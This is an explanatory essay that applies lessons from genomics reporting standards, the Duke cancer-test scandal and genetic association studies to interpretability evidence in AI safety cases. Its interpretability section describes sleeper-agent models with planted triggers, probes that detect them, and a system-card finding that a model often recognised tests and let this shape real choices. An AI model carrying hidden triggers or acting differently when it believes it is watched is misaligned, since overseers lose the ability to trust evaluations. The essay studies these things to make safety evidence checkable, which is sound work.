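# Scientific reporting standards and what they teach interpretability research used as safety evidence

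## Reporting standards, interpretability methods and safety cases

A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a study must disclose so that others can judge, repeat or reuse it. Genomics, clinical medicine and crystallography (which works out how atoms are arranged in a molecule, usually from the way a crystal scatters X-rays) have such standards. Researchers wrote them partly because they could not otherwise check one another's published results. Interpretability research, which explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, is a younger field with no settled standard. Its findings have nonetheless begun to appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

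### What a standard can demand

People often use the term "reporting standards" for four different demands. Suppose a laboratory announces a blood test for a disease, tested on 200 patients and 200 healthy volunteers. A journal might ask the laboratory to disclose its method: how it recruited people and stored the samples, which instrument it used and what reading counted as positive. It might ask for deposition, which means placing the data, here 400 sets of raw readings, in a public archive, usually as a condition of publication. It might ask for registration, a public, dated statement of the study's question, outcomes and analysis, made before the laboratory knows the results. Without registration, a laboratory can make a poor test look good by trying twenty cut-offs and publishing the best one, and someone who reads only the paper has no way to notice. The journal might also require the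 measurements to pass a quality check, for instance that two readings of the same sample agree to within 5 per cent.

Only the quality check concerns how good the work is, while disclosure, deposition and registration concern what outsiders can see. A laboratory can satisfy any one of these last three and ignore the other two. For example, it can describe its method in full but keep the readings private, or deposit every reading without saying which analysis it had planned.

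A study can meet all four demands and still be wrong. Suppose the patients' samples sat in a freezer for two years while the volunteers' samples were fresh, and the instrument was picking up a protein that breaks down in storage. The laboratory listed the storage time of every sample, deposited its readings, followed its registered analysis and passed the 5 per cent check. Its report is complete, but its test detects how long the blood was stored rather than whether the person has the disease. Complete reporting gives readers a chance to discover this, because they can see the storage times and suspect the flaw. It is also common for a badly reported study to be correct, though nobody outside the laboratory can tell.

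Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the same data and code, while replicating a finding means obtaining it from new data or a new experiment. Many people treat the two words as synonyms, and some fields swap their meanings. In the blood-test example, anyone who downloads the 400 readings and reruns the analysis will reproduce the flawed result exactly. A second laboratory that draws fresh blood from both groups will fail to replicate it. But if that laboratory also stores its patients' samples for longer, it will repeat the mistake and get the same result, so even a successful replication is hard to interpret unless both teams have disclosed what they did.

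A reporting standard becomes binding only at an enforcement point, when someone can refuse a study that breaks it. An editor can refuse at submission, an archive at upload, a funder before paying the next instalment, and a regulator before approving a product.

### Four kinds of interpretability result

A language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. At each layer it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and the components that produce them. Much of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers four methods, each of which produces a different kind of result.

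A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Probes first became popular between 2016 and 2019 and remain one of the field's most widely used tools. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then switch to a harmful policy. The team recorded activations for pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute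 this partly to the wide separation between the two groups of activations, which may be more likely with a planted trigger than with a natural fault. A result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

A flexible enough classifier can find a pattern almost anywhere, so a probe's accuracy means little without a null baseline, which comes from running the same method where there is nothing to find, such as on a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang introduced a related control in 2019. They trained the probe on random labels as well and subtracted that accuracy from its accuracy on the real property, calling the difference "selectivity". If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real property and 85 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its accuracy reflects its capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

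**Activation patching.** Here researchers replace an internal activation with one from another input and see how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Measure its preference for the answer as its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and call this M. Then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", copy the activation of one component from that run, and paste it into the Eiffel Tower run. The effect of the component is

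effect = M(original run) − M(patched run).

If M falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, and the researcher concludes that the component carries information the answer depends on. This causal claim needs an identification assumption, which is a condition that must hold for the experiment to support the claim. Here, the landmark must be the only relevant difference between the pasted activation and the original. If the two prompts also split into different numbers of tokens, the paste may disturb the model's record of word positions, and the drop in M would then have two possible causes.

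**Sparse autoencoders.** Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If h is the vector of activations, the SAE looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are the features, and a list of coefficients z, mostly zeros, such that h ≈ Dz. In the standard version training minimises

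‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and name it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 case in which a single feature's activity tracked whether English sentences were acceptable more accurately than the test set's official labels did. They add that, more often, no small set of features matches the concept a user wants. Researchers have since trained and published SAEs for newer open models, including Google's Gemma 3. A feature's name is still a human interpretation of examples and needs to be checked with further tests.

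**Circuits.** A circuit is a set of model components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is continuing a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, do this together in a small two-layer model. One head writes a trace of each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, the other head locates the position with that trace and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. More recent work, such as Ameisen and colleagues (2025), maps circuits for individual prompts in large language models. It keeps the model's attention heads but replaces the other main components, the blocks that process each position separately, with learned features.

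Researchers can test a circuit claim in two ways. Disabling the circuit should damage the behaviour (necessity), and replacing all activations outside it should preserve the behaviour (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. A claim to have found the circuit for a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless the paper reports how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

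### Claims, arguments and evidence

Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the AI developer write the case and an evaluator, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, assess it. The case covers a particular system in a particular setting for a limited time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties the safety argument to a specific training or deployment context. It expects the argument to combine test results, conceptual and mathematical reasoning, failed attempts by well-motivated attackers, and facts about the company.

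*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of component that many safety cases share. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as "this model cannot carry out attack X". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results, field data or a proof. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence, and is the part authors most easily leave unstated. The paper lists mechanistic evidence, which includes interpretability, alongside test data, expert judgement and formal methods.

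In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used interpretability evidence as one part of a larger safety argument. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable deployed model, had no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that the model would pursue consistently across ordinary use and that could lead to potentially catastrophic sabotage. It made three supporting claims. The first was that models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to acquire such goals. The second was that an alignment assessment, made up of simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, found no evidence of them. The third was that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from such an assessment. Anthropic held that none of these claims would suffice alone, but that together they made the chance of such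 goals very low.

Interpretability enters the safety case mainly through the alignment assessment. Suppose that assessment had included a probe for deceptive intent, and the probe had stayed below its alarm level on a thousand simulated tasks. Those low scores would be the evidence for the claim that the assessment found no sign of dangerous goals. Somebody would also have to write down and defend the argument linking the two, which is that a model with such goals would have represented deception on at least some of these tasks, in a form this probe can read. The paper that introduced the probe might have shown that it works on sleeper agents, but the safety case depends on the separate question of whether it works on an undiscovered goal in a different model.

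The Opus 4.6 claim is an absence claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective. Most interpretability papers make presence claims, for example that a layer encodes the trigger or that two heads perform the copying. One sound demonstration can establish a presence claim. An absence claim rests on a failure to find the property, which could mean either that the property is absent or that the method missed it. Readers of an absence claim therefore also need to know how often the method would find the property if it were present.

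Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. This is awkward for the field, because the safety claims that most need interpretability are the ones least supported by a negative result from a probe, its most common tool. Developers still make such claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers newer models, includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment.

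### Evidence that an outsider can check

Interpretability findings reach the public in research papers and company reports, which are written by the people who did the work and don't have to follow an agreed list of what to report. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that people in safety-critical industries cannot certify the field's findings because it has no standard system for auditing its experiments.

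The system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a small example of how an exact percentage can be of limited use to readers who cannot tell what went into it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readings tied particular states to the model's actions. On 43 per cent of transcripts the score for "evaluation awareness" was 6 or more, which meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the true prevalence unclear, and that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

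Outside reviewers have had varying access to the evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other materials, and judged the evidence generally clear. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. A reviewer with only the internal report can check whether its argument is coherent, but would need the probe, the activations and the code to test whether the probe would have fired.

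Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, studied a fictional robotics firm deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. They concluded that companies building on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

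A safety case needs evidence that someone outside the team can check. What would researchers have to disclose, deposit or declare in advance for an interpretability result to count as such evidence? Genomics, clinical trials and crystallography have each introduced versions of these requirements, and researchers in each field have measured what changed afterwards.

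## The MIAME list for gene-expression studies and the Duke cancer tests

MIAME, a widely copied reporting standard in genomics, was written to address problems with a single instrument, the microarray. Leading journals began to require it within a year. A few years later, doctors at Duke University used faulty microarray tests to choose chemotherapy for cancer patients, and two outside statisticians used public data to work out what had gone wrong.

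### What a microarray measures

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but different cells use them to different degrees. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, and biologists call the amount of this RNA the gene's expression. A microarray measures the expression of thousands of genes at once. It is a small slide covered in spots, each holding many copies of a DNA fragment that matches one gene. Researchers extract RNA from a sample, such as a piece of a tumour, label it with a fluorescent dye and wash it over the slide. RNA from each gene sticks to the matching spot (hybridisation), and a scanner records how brightly each spot glows, which increases with the amount of RNA stuck to it.

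Software turns the scan into numbers. After several rounds of adjustment, the researchers have a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, and they draw their conclusions from this table.

Brightness has no natural unit, however. It varies with the amount of RNA, the dye, the scanner and the design of the slide. Researchers try to remove these differences by rescaling the numbers (normalisation), but in the early years every laboratory did this its own way. Most experiments gave only a ratio between the sample and a reference sample, and laboratories rarely shared a reference. Suppose a gene's spot is twice as bright for a tumour as for the reference. A reader who has only the ratio cannot tell whether the two readings were 20,000 and 10,000 or 60 and 30, and readings as low as 60 and 30 may be little more than background glow.

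Laboratories typically put their data on their own websites in their own formats, if they released them at all, and most did not describe their samples well enough for others to use the data. When two studies had different results for a gene, the cause might be the biology or the scanner, and outsiders could not tell which.

### The six items

The Microarray Gene Expression Data Society, a grass-roots group that began work in 1999, proposed a remedy in December 2001. Its Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, or MIAME, describes what researchers must disclose so that others can interpret an experiment and check its results. The FGED Society, as the group later called itself, picks out six critical items:

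1. **Raw data** for each hybridisation. With these, another analyst can try a different normalisation and see whether the result survives.
2. **Processed data**, meaning the final table from which the researchers drew their conclusions.
3. **Sample annotation**: what each sample was, and what the researchers varied, such as the compound and the dose.
4. **Experimental design**, including which raw file belongs to which sample and which measurements are repeats. If a laboratory runs tissue from three mice on two slides each, it has six slides but only three independent animals.
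5. **Array annotation**, which identifies the gene or DNA sequence at each spot.
6. **Protocols** for the laboratory work and the data processing, such as the normalisation method.

The 2001 version also asked for the scanned images. Most of the working group considered them essential, but a sizeable minority did not, and they took up a lot of disk space. The examples of raw data in the society's later summary are the files of spot intensities that software extracts from the images.

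MIAME does not set a minimum for quality or prescribe any instrument, software or method of analysis, because its authors expected the technology to keep changing. They meant it as a guide for cooperative researchers and did not try to close every loophole.

Under the six items, researchers must explain how they got from the slides to the processed table, but not how they got from the table to a conclusion, for example by choosing a set of genes and fitting a model to them. They also don't have to provide their code. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* encountered a related gap when it pooled six studies of a muscle-wasting disease. The guidelines cover how researchers report their data processing, but not which results they present or in what form. Only four of the top-ranked genes in the pooled analysis appeared by name in the original publications.

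### Journals and archives

In the summer of 2002 the society sent journals an open letter with a checklist for authors. *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* agreed that year to require MIAME, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory tests for liver damage. Some journals made exceptions. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make compliance mandatory unless a study had used microarrays only as a first screen to pick a few genes for deeper study. The journal preferred to be less strict about archives for the time being.

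Two years after the first letter, most major journals required MIAME, but much of the data was still on authors' own websites. The society had not at first required authors to deposit data in public archives, because the archives were new and uploading was laborious. Once the upload tools had improved, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004), in *Microarray Data Standards*, asked journals to refuse any microarray paper that lacked an accession number, which is an archive's permanent label for a dataset. This rule was practical to enforce because an editor can see at once that a number is missing, but may struggle to judge whether a methods section is complete.

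The main archives are the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs, and ArrayExpress at the European Bioinformatics Institute. *ArrayExpress update* describes how deposition works there. A researcher uploads the data and receives an accession number. Only the researcher and authorised people such as reviewers can see the data until a publication cites the number or the researcher's chosen release date arrives. ArrayExpress automatically scores each submission against MIAME so that users can quickly find well-documented datasets. It also imports data from GEO. This kind of scoring can check that a file of sample labels is present, but not that the labels are correct.

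Many laboratories now measure expression by sequencing RNA instead of with microarrays, and the six items in NCBI's *GEO and MIAME* are worded to cover both methods. Brazma's *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (2009) reports that researchers had copied the list for many other technologies. Some researchers now call for a similar list in interpretability. The society has closed.

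### An audit of 18 papers

In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues describe how four teams of outside analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 microarray articles that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams worked independently on each article, using the disclosed data and methods. They reproduced two of the 18 results in principle and six partially or with some discrepancies, but could not reproduce the other ten.

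Missing data was the main reason for failure. When the analysts had the data but got different numbers, the original authors had usually not described the samples or processing steps fully enough. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) point out in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that *Nature Genetics* was already requiring authors to deposit all their raw data in public archives. The journal had evidently published papers that did not comply.

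The audit covered only one journal and one result per paper. It had no comparison group from before MIAME, so it cannot show whether the list helped. It also tested only whether analysts could reproduce the results, not whether the results were right. Ioannidis and colleagues recommended that journals enforce data availability more strictly. They also wanted authors to go beyond MIAME and publish an explicit record of how they analysed the data.

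Larger surveys of deposition found similar gaps. *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* identified 10,557 articles from 2001 to 2009 that had collected microarray data, and found datasets in GEO or ArrayExpress for 2,617 of them (25 per cent). The search may have missed some public datasets. *Who Shares?*, which searched the two archives for each article's identification number, cites an earlier check in which this method found 77 per cent of public datasets. If the same rate applied to the larger survey, the true share would be about a third. The period also includes years before most journals had any rule, which lowers the average.

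*Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* looked at 48 studies that used gene expression to sort samples into classes, as the Duke tests did. By February 2014 only eight had both raw and processed data in either archive, and another three had only processed data. The survey left normalisation and corrections for differences between batches of slides out of its analysis because most of the 48 studies gave too little information about these steps.

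### The Duke signatures

Many chemotherapy drugs help only some of the patients who receive them. In October 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method in *Nature Medicine* for predicting who would benefit. It relied on the NCI-60, a panel of laboratory-grown tumour cells on which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests drugs. The panel's gene expression and its sensitivity to every chemotherapy drug in use are public. For each drug, the method had three steps:

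1. Choose the cell lines that are most sensitive and most resistant to the drug.
2. Find the genes whose expression differs most between the two groups. These genes are the drug's "signature".
3. Fit a model to those genes that classifies a new sample as sensitive or resistant, and apply it to a patient's tumour.

The team reported success with seven drugs, and *Discover* magazine named the method one of the top six genetics stories of 2006. In 2007 the team added signatures for two more drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed. Duke then opened three trials that used the tests to choose each patient's treatment. The enrolment figures below come from the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) and run to July 2010.

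| Trial | Disease | The test chose between | Start | Enrolled (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP0602 | Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin and pemetrexed | February 2007 | 47 (80) |
| TOP0703 | Early-stage lung cancer | Vinorelbine and pemetrexed | October 2007 | 24 (117) |
| BOP0801 | Early-stage breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | April 2008 | 56 (270) |

Even by the team's own account, some of the tests had little support. The team had checked the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer cells and tumours, but the test was first used in lung cancer patients. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti wrote that the team had been unable to validate the pemetrexed test in patient samples and that using it to sort patients was probably premature. The TOP0703 trial had already been open for five months. The team appears never to have published the vinorelbine test.

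### Reconstructing the analysis

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where colleagues wanted to use the Duke method. They could not reproduce the published results from the available data and the methods section, and seven months of correspondence with the Duke team did not settle their questions. In a letter to *Nature Medicine*, Baggerly and Coombes (2007) reported that the expression pattern for docetaxel cleanly separated sensitive from resistant cell lines but placed breast cancer patients in the middle, with responders and non-responders overlapping. They also objected that the Duke team had combined training and test data when choosing how much weight to give each gene. This can produce predictions that look better than chance but point in the wrong direction.

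Their 2009 paper goes through the signatures drug by drug. For doxorubicin, the clue was that the proportions of sensitive and resistant patients were almost reversed between the Duke paper and the GEO records. The Duke paper described test samples from 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The GEO records, under the accession numbers the paper gave for these samples, also covered 122 patients but listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant.

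The Duke team had posted a data file with 144 columns, 22 for the cell lines that trained the model and 122 for the patients. Neither the rows nor the columns had names. Baggerly and Coombes rescaled the public NCI-60 data in the way the file seemed to require, then compared every row with every row in the file until they had perfect matches for all 8,958, which identified the 22 cell lines. The file had the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels reversed. Its supposedly doxorubicin-sensitive group included a line called NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

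Only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The team published a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were duplicates and six were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

The cisplatin signature had a different fault. Someone had matched the gene names to the wrong rows of the data table, so nearly every name on the published list of 45 belonged to the gene in the adjacent row. The listed genes did not separate the sensitive cell lines from the resistant ones, but the two groups separated clearly when the statisticians replaced each gene with the one a row below. They then ran the Duke team's software and reproduced the published figure exactly.

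The shift accounted for 41 of the 45 entries. The software did not produce the other four, which were measurements of DNA-repair genes. The Duke paper had singled out these genes as a biological reason to believe the signature, since cells that repair DNA well can resist cisplatin. Two of the four measurements could not have come from the experiment, because it did not use the type of array they belong to.

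The pemetrexed list had the same one-row shift, and its sensitive and resistant labels were also reversed. The statisticians did not think the method worked, because its predictions were no better than chance when they applied it without the errors. If it did work, patients in the trials might have been assigned the drug their tumours resisted.

In 2007, a European breast cancer study seemed to confirm the method and suggested that the predictions could raise response rates from 44 to 70 per cent. The raw data files recorded the time and scanner used for each sample. The laboratory had processed all the samples from one treatment group after all the samples from the other, and on a different scanner, so any difference between the groups could have come from the equipment. For the best single prediction, the study's scores gave an AUROC of 0.943. When the statisticians tried to recalculate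 those scores, they got an AUROC of 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

The statisticians found these errors largely by using the kinds of material on the MIAME list. They used sample annotation in GEO to find the reversed proportions, array annotation to find the two foreign measurements, and the raw files to find the confusion of treatment with processing date. MIAME was not the only reason this material was available, since the NCI had released its cell-line data for its own reasons and the Duke team had put its software online. But without public data, the statisticians would have had only the published figures to examine.

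Baggerly and Coombes still had to guess how the Duke team had done its analysis. The Duke papers did not say which cell lines went into which group or how the team had combined predictions for several drugs, and the six MIAME items do not cover steps like these. They call this kind of reconstruction "forensic bioinformatics" and say it is time-consuming. They expected that journals and funders would eventually have to require complete scripts as well as raw data.

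### Four years to a retraction

*Nature Medicine* printed the first letter in November 2007, thirteen months after the paper, with a reply from Potti and Nevins. The two admitted some errors in the posted files but called the approach "reproducible and robust" and said that the statisticians had used different methods. The team maintained that nearly all the mistakes were clerical and had no effect on the tests. Readers of the journal would have seen two groups of experts disagreeing.

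The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* declined a letter about the cisplatin paper, and in 2008 *Lancet Oncology* and *Nature Medicine* rejected further letters. The full reconstruction came out in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* in September 2009, when two of the trials had been running for about two years.

Duke had several committees that might have stopped the trials. The committee that judged the scientific merit of cancer trials apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers. University leaders thought the dispute was about arcane statistical methods. The genomics institute ran the trials itself, outside the cancer centre's usual supervision, and some investigators had undisclosed patents or ties to companies that planned to sell the tests. Duke's ethics board believed that the trials did not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), partly because the tests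 were used only to choose among standard treatments, but the FDA wrote to the investigators in 2009 that the trials did need it.

After the NCI contacted Duke in September 2009, Duke suspended the trials and commissioned two outside statisticians to review the tests. During the review, Baggerly found that all the validation samples in some newly posted data were mislabeled, and he sent Duke a report. Nevins asked the university to withhold it from the reviewers, and the university did. The reviewers complained that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough for anyone to replicate the findings. They still concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

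In April 2010 the NCI discovered that one of its grants was partly paying for TOP0602, so it demanded the data and code. Its own analysts could not reproduce the cisplatin results, and in June it told Duke to find the original raw data. In July a newsletter, *The Cancer Letter*, reported that Potti had misstated his credentials, and 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials. Duke suspended the trials again that month. In October Duke told the NCI that several of the datasets behind the cisplatin test were corrupt, and it then ended all three trials. The *Nature Medicine* paper was retracted in January 2011, more than four years after it appeared.

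A purely formal check would not have caught the corrupt data. One dataset came from a breast cancer trial at MD Anderson in which 34 patients had responded to treatment and 99 had not. The Duke version had the same totals, but 12 responders were labeled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. The test appeared to work only with the wrong labels. Anyone who downloaded the Duke file and code would have reproduced the published result exactly.

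In that case MD Anderson held a correct copy for comparison. For the cisplatin test, the Duke team had itself measured the drug sensitivity of ovarian cancer cells, so no outsider had anything to compare the numbers with. A Duke statistician, William Barry, checked the source records and found that they differed from the figures the team had given the NCI. With the true figures, the test's predictions were no longer associated with sensitivity. A deposited file would not have exposed the discrepancy unless someone had also compared it with the laboratory's records.

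The NCI acted faster on another Duke test, the Lung Metagene Score. When it approved a separate lung cancer trial involving the score, it worried about differences between laboratory batches and insisted that the score not direct anyone's treatment. It did not yet have the data or code. It asked for both in November 2009, and by February 2010 it had found that the model was unstable and that it could not reproduce an earlier check of the test's performance. In March it told the trial's organisers to stop using the score to group patients. The reanalysis took about three months because the NCI had the materials, a statistician with time to study them and authority over the trial.

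### Fixing a test before it guides care

In July 2010 Duke and the NCI asked the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, how researchers should develop tests of this kind. Its 2012 report covers all "omics" tests, which measure large sets of molecules such as genes, RNA or proteins. The report's main rule is that researchers must finalize every detail of a test and confirm it on independent data before using it to guide anyone's care.

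The rule guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training samples and fails on new ones. Researchers derived the doxorubicin signature from 12,558 measurements on 22 cell lines. Even if none of these measurements were related to the drug, about 126 would differ between the sensitive and resistant groups at the 1 per cent significance level by chance. A researcher could easily build a 50-gene signature from these chance differences, and it would look excellent on the original 22 lines. Fields that search this widely therefore need much stricter thresholds.

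The Institute of Medicine divides test development into stages. In the discovery phase, researchers build the model and then "lock down" the whole computation, from the treatment of the raw data to the final formula and any cut-off score. Next they run the locked test on samples they did not use to build it. Where feasible, they should not know the patients' outcomes until they have the test's predictions. A certified clinical laboratory then checks that the test measures what it should and that its results track the disease or response in question.

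A trial may use the test to choose treatments only after this. The committee draws a "bright line" here, and any later change sends the test back to the validation phase and requires the ethics board's approval. The committee allows one exception. If no independent samples are available, researchers may skip the first confirmation and go on to laboratory validation, but the test is then more likely to fail there.

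The Duke team had not locked its models when it evaluated them. It used one cut-off for breast tumours and another for ovarian tumours. Baggerly and Coombes also found three different formulas for combining predictions about several drugs, one of which gave "probabilities" that were all greater than 1 until someone rescaled them. It is unclear which formula the European study was supposed to have confirmed. Nevins described that study as a blinded validation, but some of its co-authors told *The Cancer Letter* that it had never been blinded.

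The developer of a probe used in an AI safety case can similarly keep adjusting the layer the probe reads, the examples it is trained on and the score that triggers an alarm until it performs well on the cases at hand. Under the Institute of Medicine's rule, the developer would have to finalize all three and then test the probe on new cases before relying on it.

Beyond the data and annotation that MIAME requires, the committee also wanted journals and funders to require the analysis plan that researchers had written in advance, the computer code and a full specification of every computational step. A complete script would have shown readers the one-row shift and the three formulas, but not that 24 patients had the wrong labels. Blinding protects better against wrong labels if someone outside the team holds the outcomes until the predictions are in, because the developers then cannot alter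 the labels to suit the test.

The committee believed that its recommendations, "had [they] been available and followed", could have prevented the problems at Duke. This is plausible because a locked test that performed no better than chance would probably have failed its first blinded evaluation on new samples. But the committee offered its recommendations as best practice and had no power to impose them. *Nature Genetics* did require data deposition, and still published papers whose data the auditors could not obtain. At Duke, someone would have had to keep the trials closed until the team produced a locked test and its blinded results.

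## Thresholds, replication and shared data in genetic association studies

A genetic association study tests whether people with a disease carry a particular DNA variant more often than people without it. In the 1990s and 2000s, many studies reported genes for depression, schizophrenia or obesity that later studies could not confirm. Geneticists made most of their progress on this problem with rules about how strong the evidence must be and whether a finding holds up in new people, rather than with disclosure rules like MIAME. Meeting these rules requires very large datasets, usually pooled from many laboratories, and genomics researchers had begun sharing data on that scale in the 1990s.

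### Releasing the genome before publication

The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) was the publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. In February 1996, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded part of the work, invited about 50 scientists and administrators to a meeting in Bermuda. At the time, American funders gave laboratories six months to release their data. The meeting produced the Bermuda principles, which asked large sequencing centres to post every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 DNA letters on their own websites, preferably daily, and to send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work.

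Laboratories had practical reasons to agree to rapid release. It helped them avoid sequencing the same region twice, stopped the biggest centres from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it, and made raw sequence harder to patent. They were also under pressure. The Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded 90 per cent of the human sequencing, both made rapid release a grant condition in 1996. Germany had planned to give a group of companies three months' privileged access to its data. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote that a programme with such restrictions was not participating in the project, and by 1998 the German ministry had lifted the restrictions for its sequencing laboratories.

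Some geneticists objected to daily release on grounds of quality. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Few centres managed daily release, and in 1997 some were still releasing data only every three months. The centres also agreed that year to swap raw data, so that each could reassemble another's sequence and look for discrepancies. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Heidi Williams, which found that genes released under the Bermuda principles had 20 to 30 per cent more scientific citations than genes that a private company, Celera, had sequenced first and kept in a restricted database.

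Early release meant that anyone could download the producers' data and publish the first analysis of it. About 40 people met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to discuss this problem. Their report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), divides responsibility between three groups. Funders should require free release and also pay producers to analyse their own data. Producers should release everything immediately and, where possible, publish a "project description" of their planned analyses at the start. Users should cite this description and respect those plans, but they remain free to use the data in any way. The participants conceded that guaranteeing producers the first publication would require restrictions that defeated the purpose of free release, and they asked producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as "a necessary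 risk".

These duties applied only to "community resource projects", which exist mainly to create data for others to use. Early release remained voluntary for an ordinary study of a disease.

### Why most candidate-gene findings were false

Human genomes differ at millions of positions. The most common difference is a change in a single DNA letter, called a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP). When measuring each variant was expensive, researchers picked a "candidate gene" that seemed biologically plausible and tested one or two variants in it. For depression, they often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that some antidepressants block. One variant in this gene, 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long form.

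Early studies linked 5-HTTLPR to depression, but replication attempts gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short form of 5-HTTLPR. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, and many researchers began looking for similar interactions between genes and environments. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes for depression, with conflicting results.

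Most of these studies were far too small. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 103 gene–environment studies in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009, which had a median sample of 345 people. The strongest single variant in a large 2018 study of depression changes the odds of the illness by about 4 per cent, and a study would need about 34,100 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

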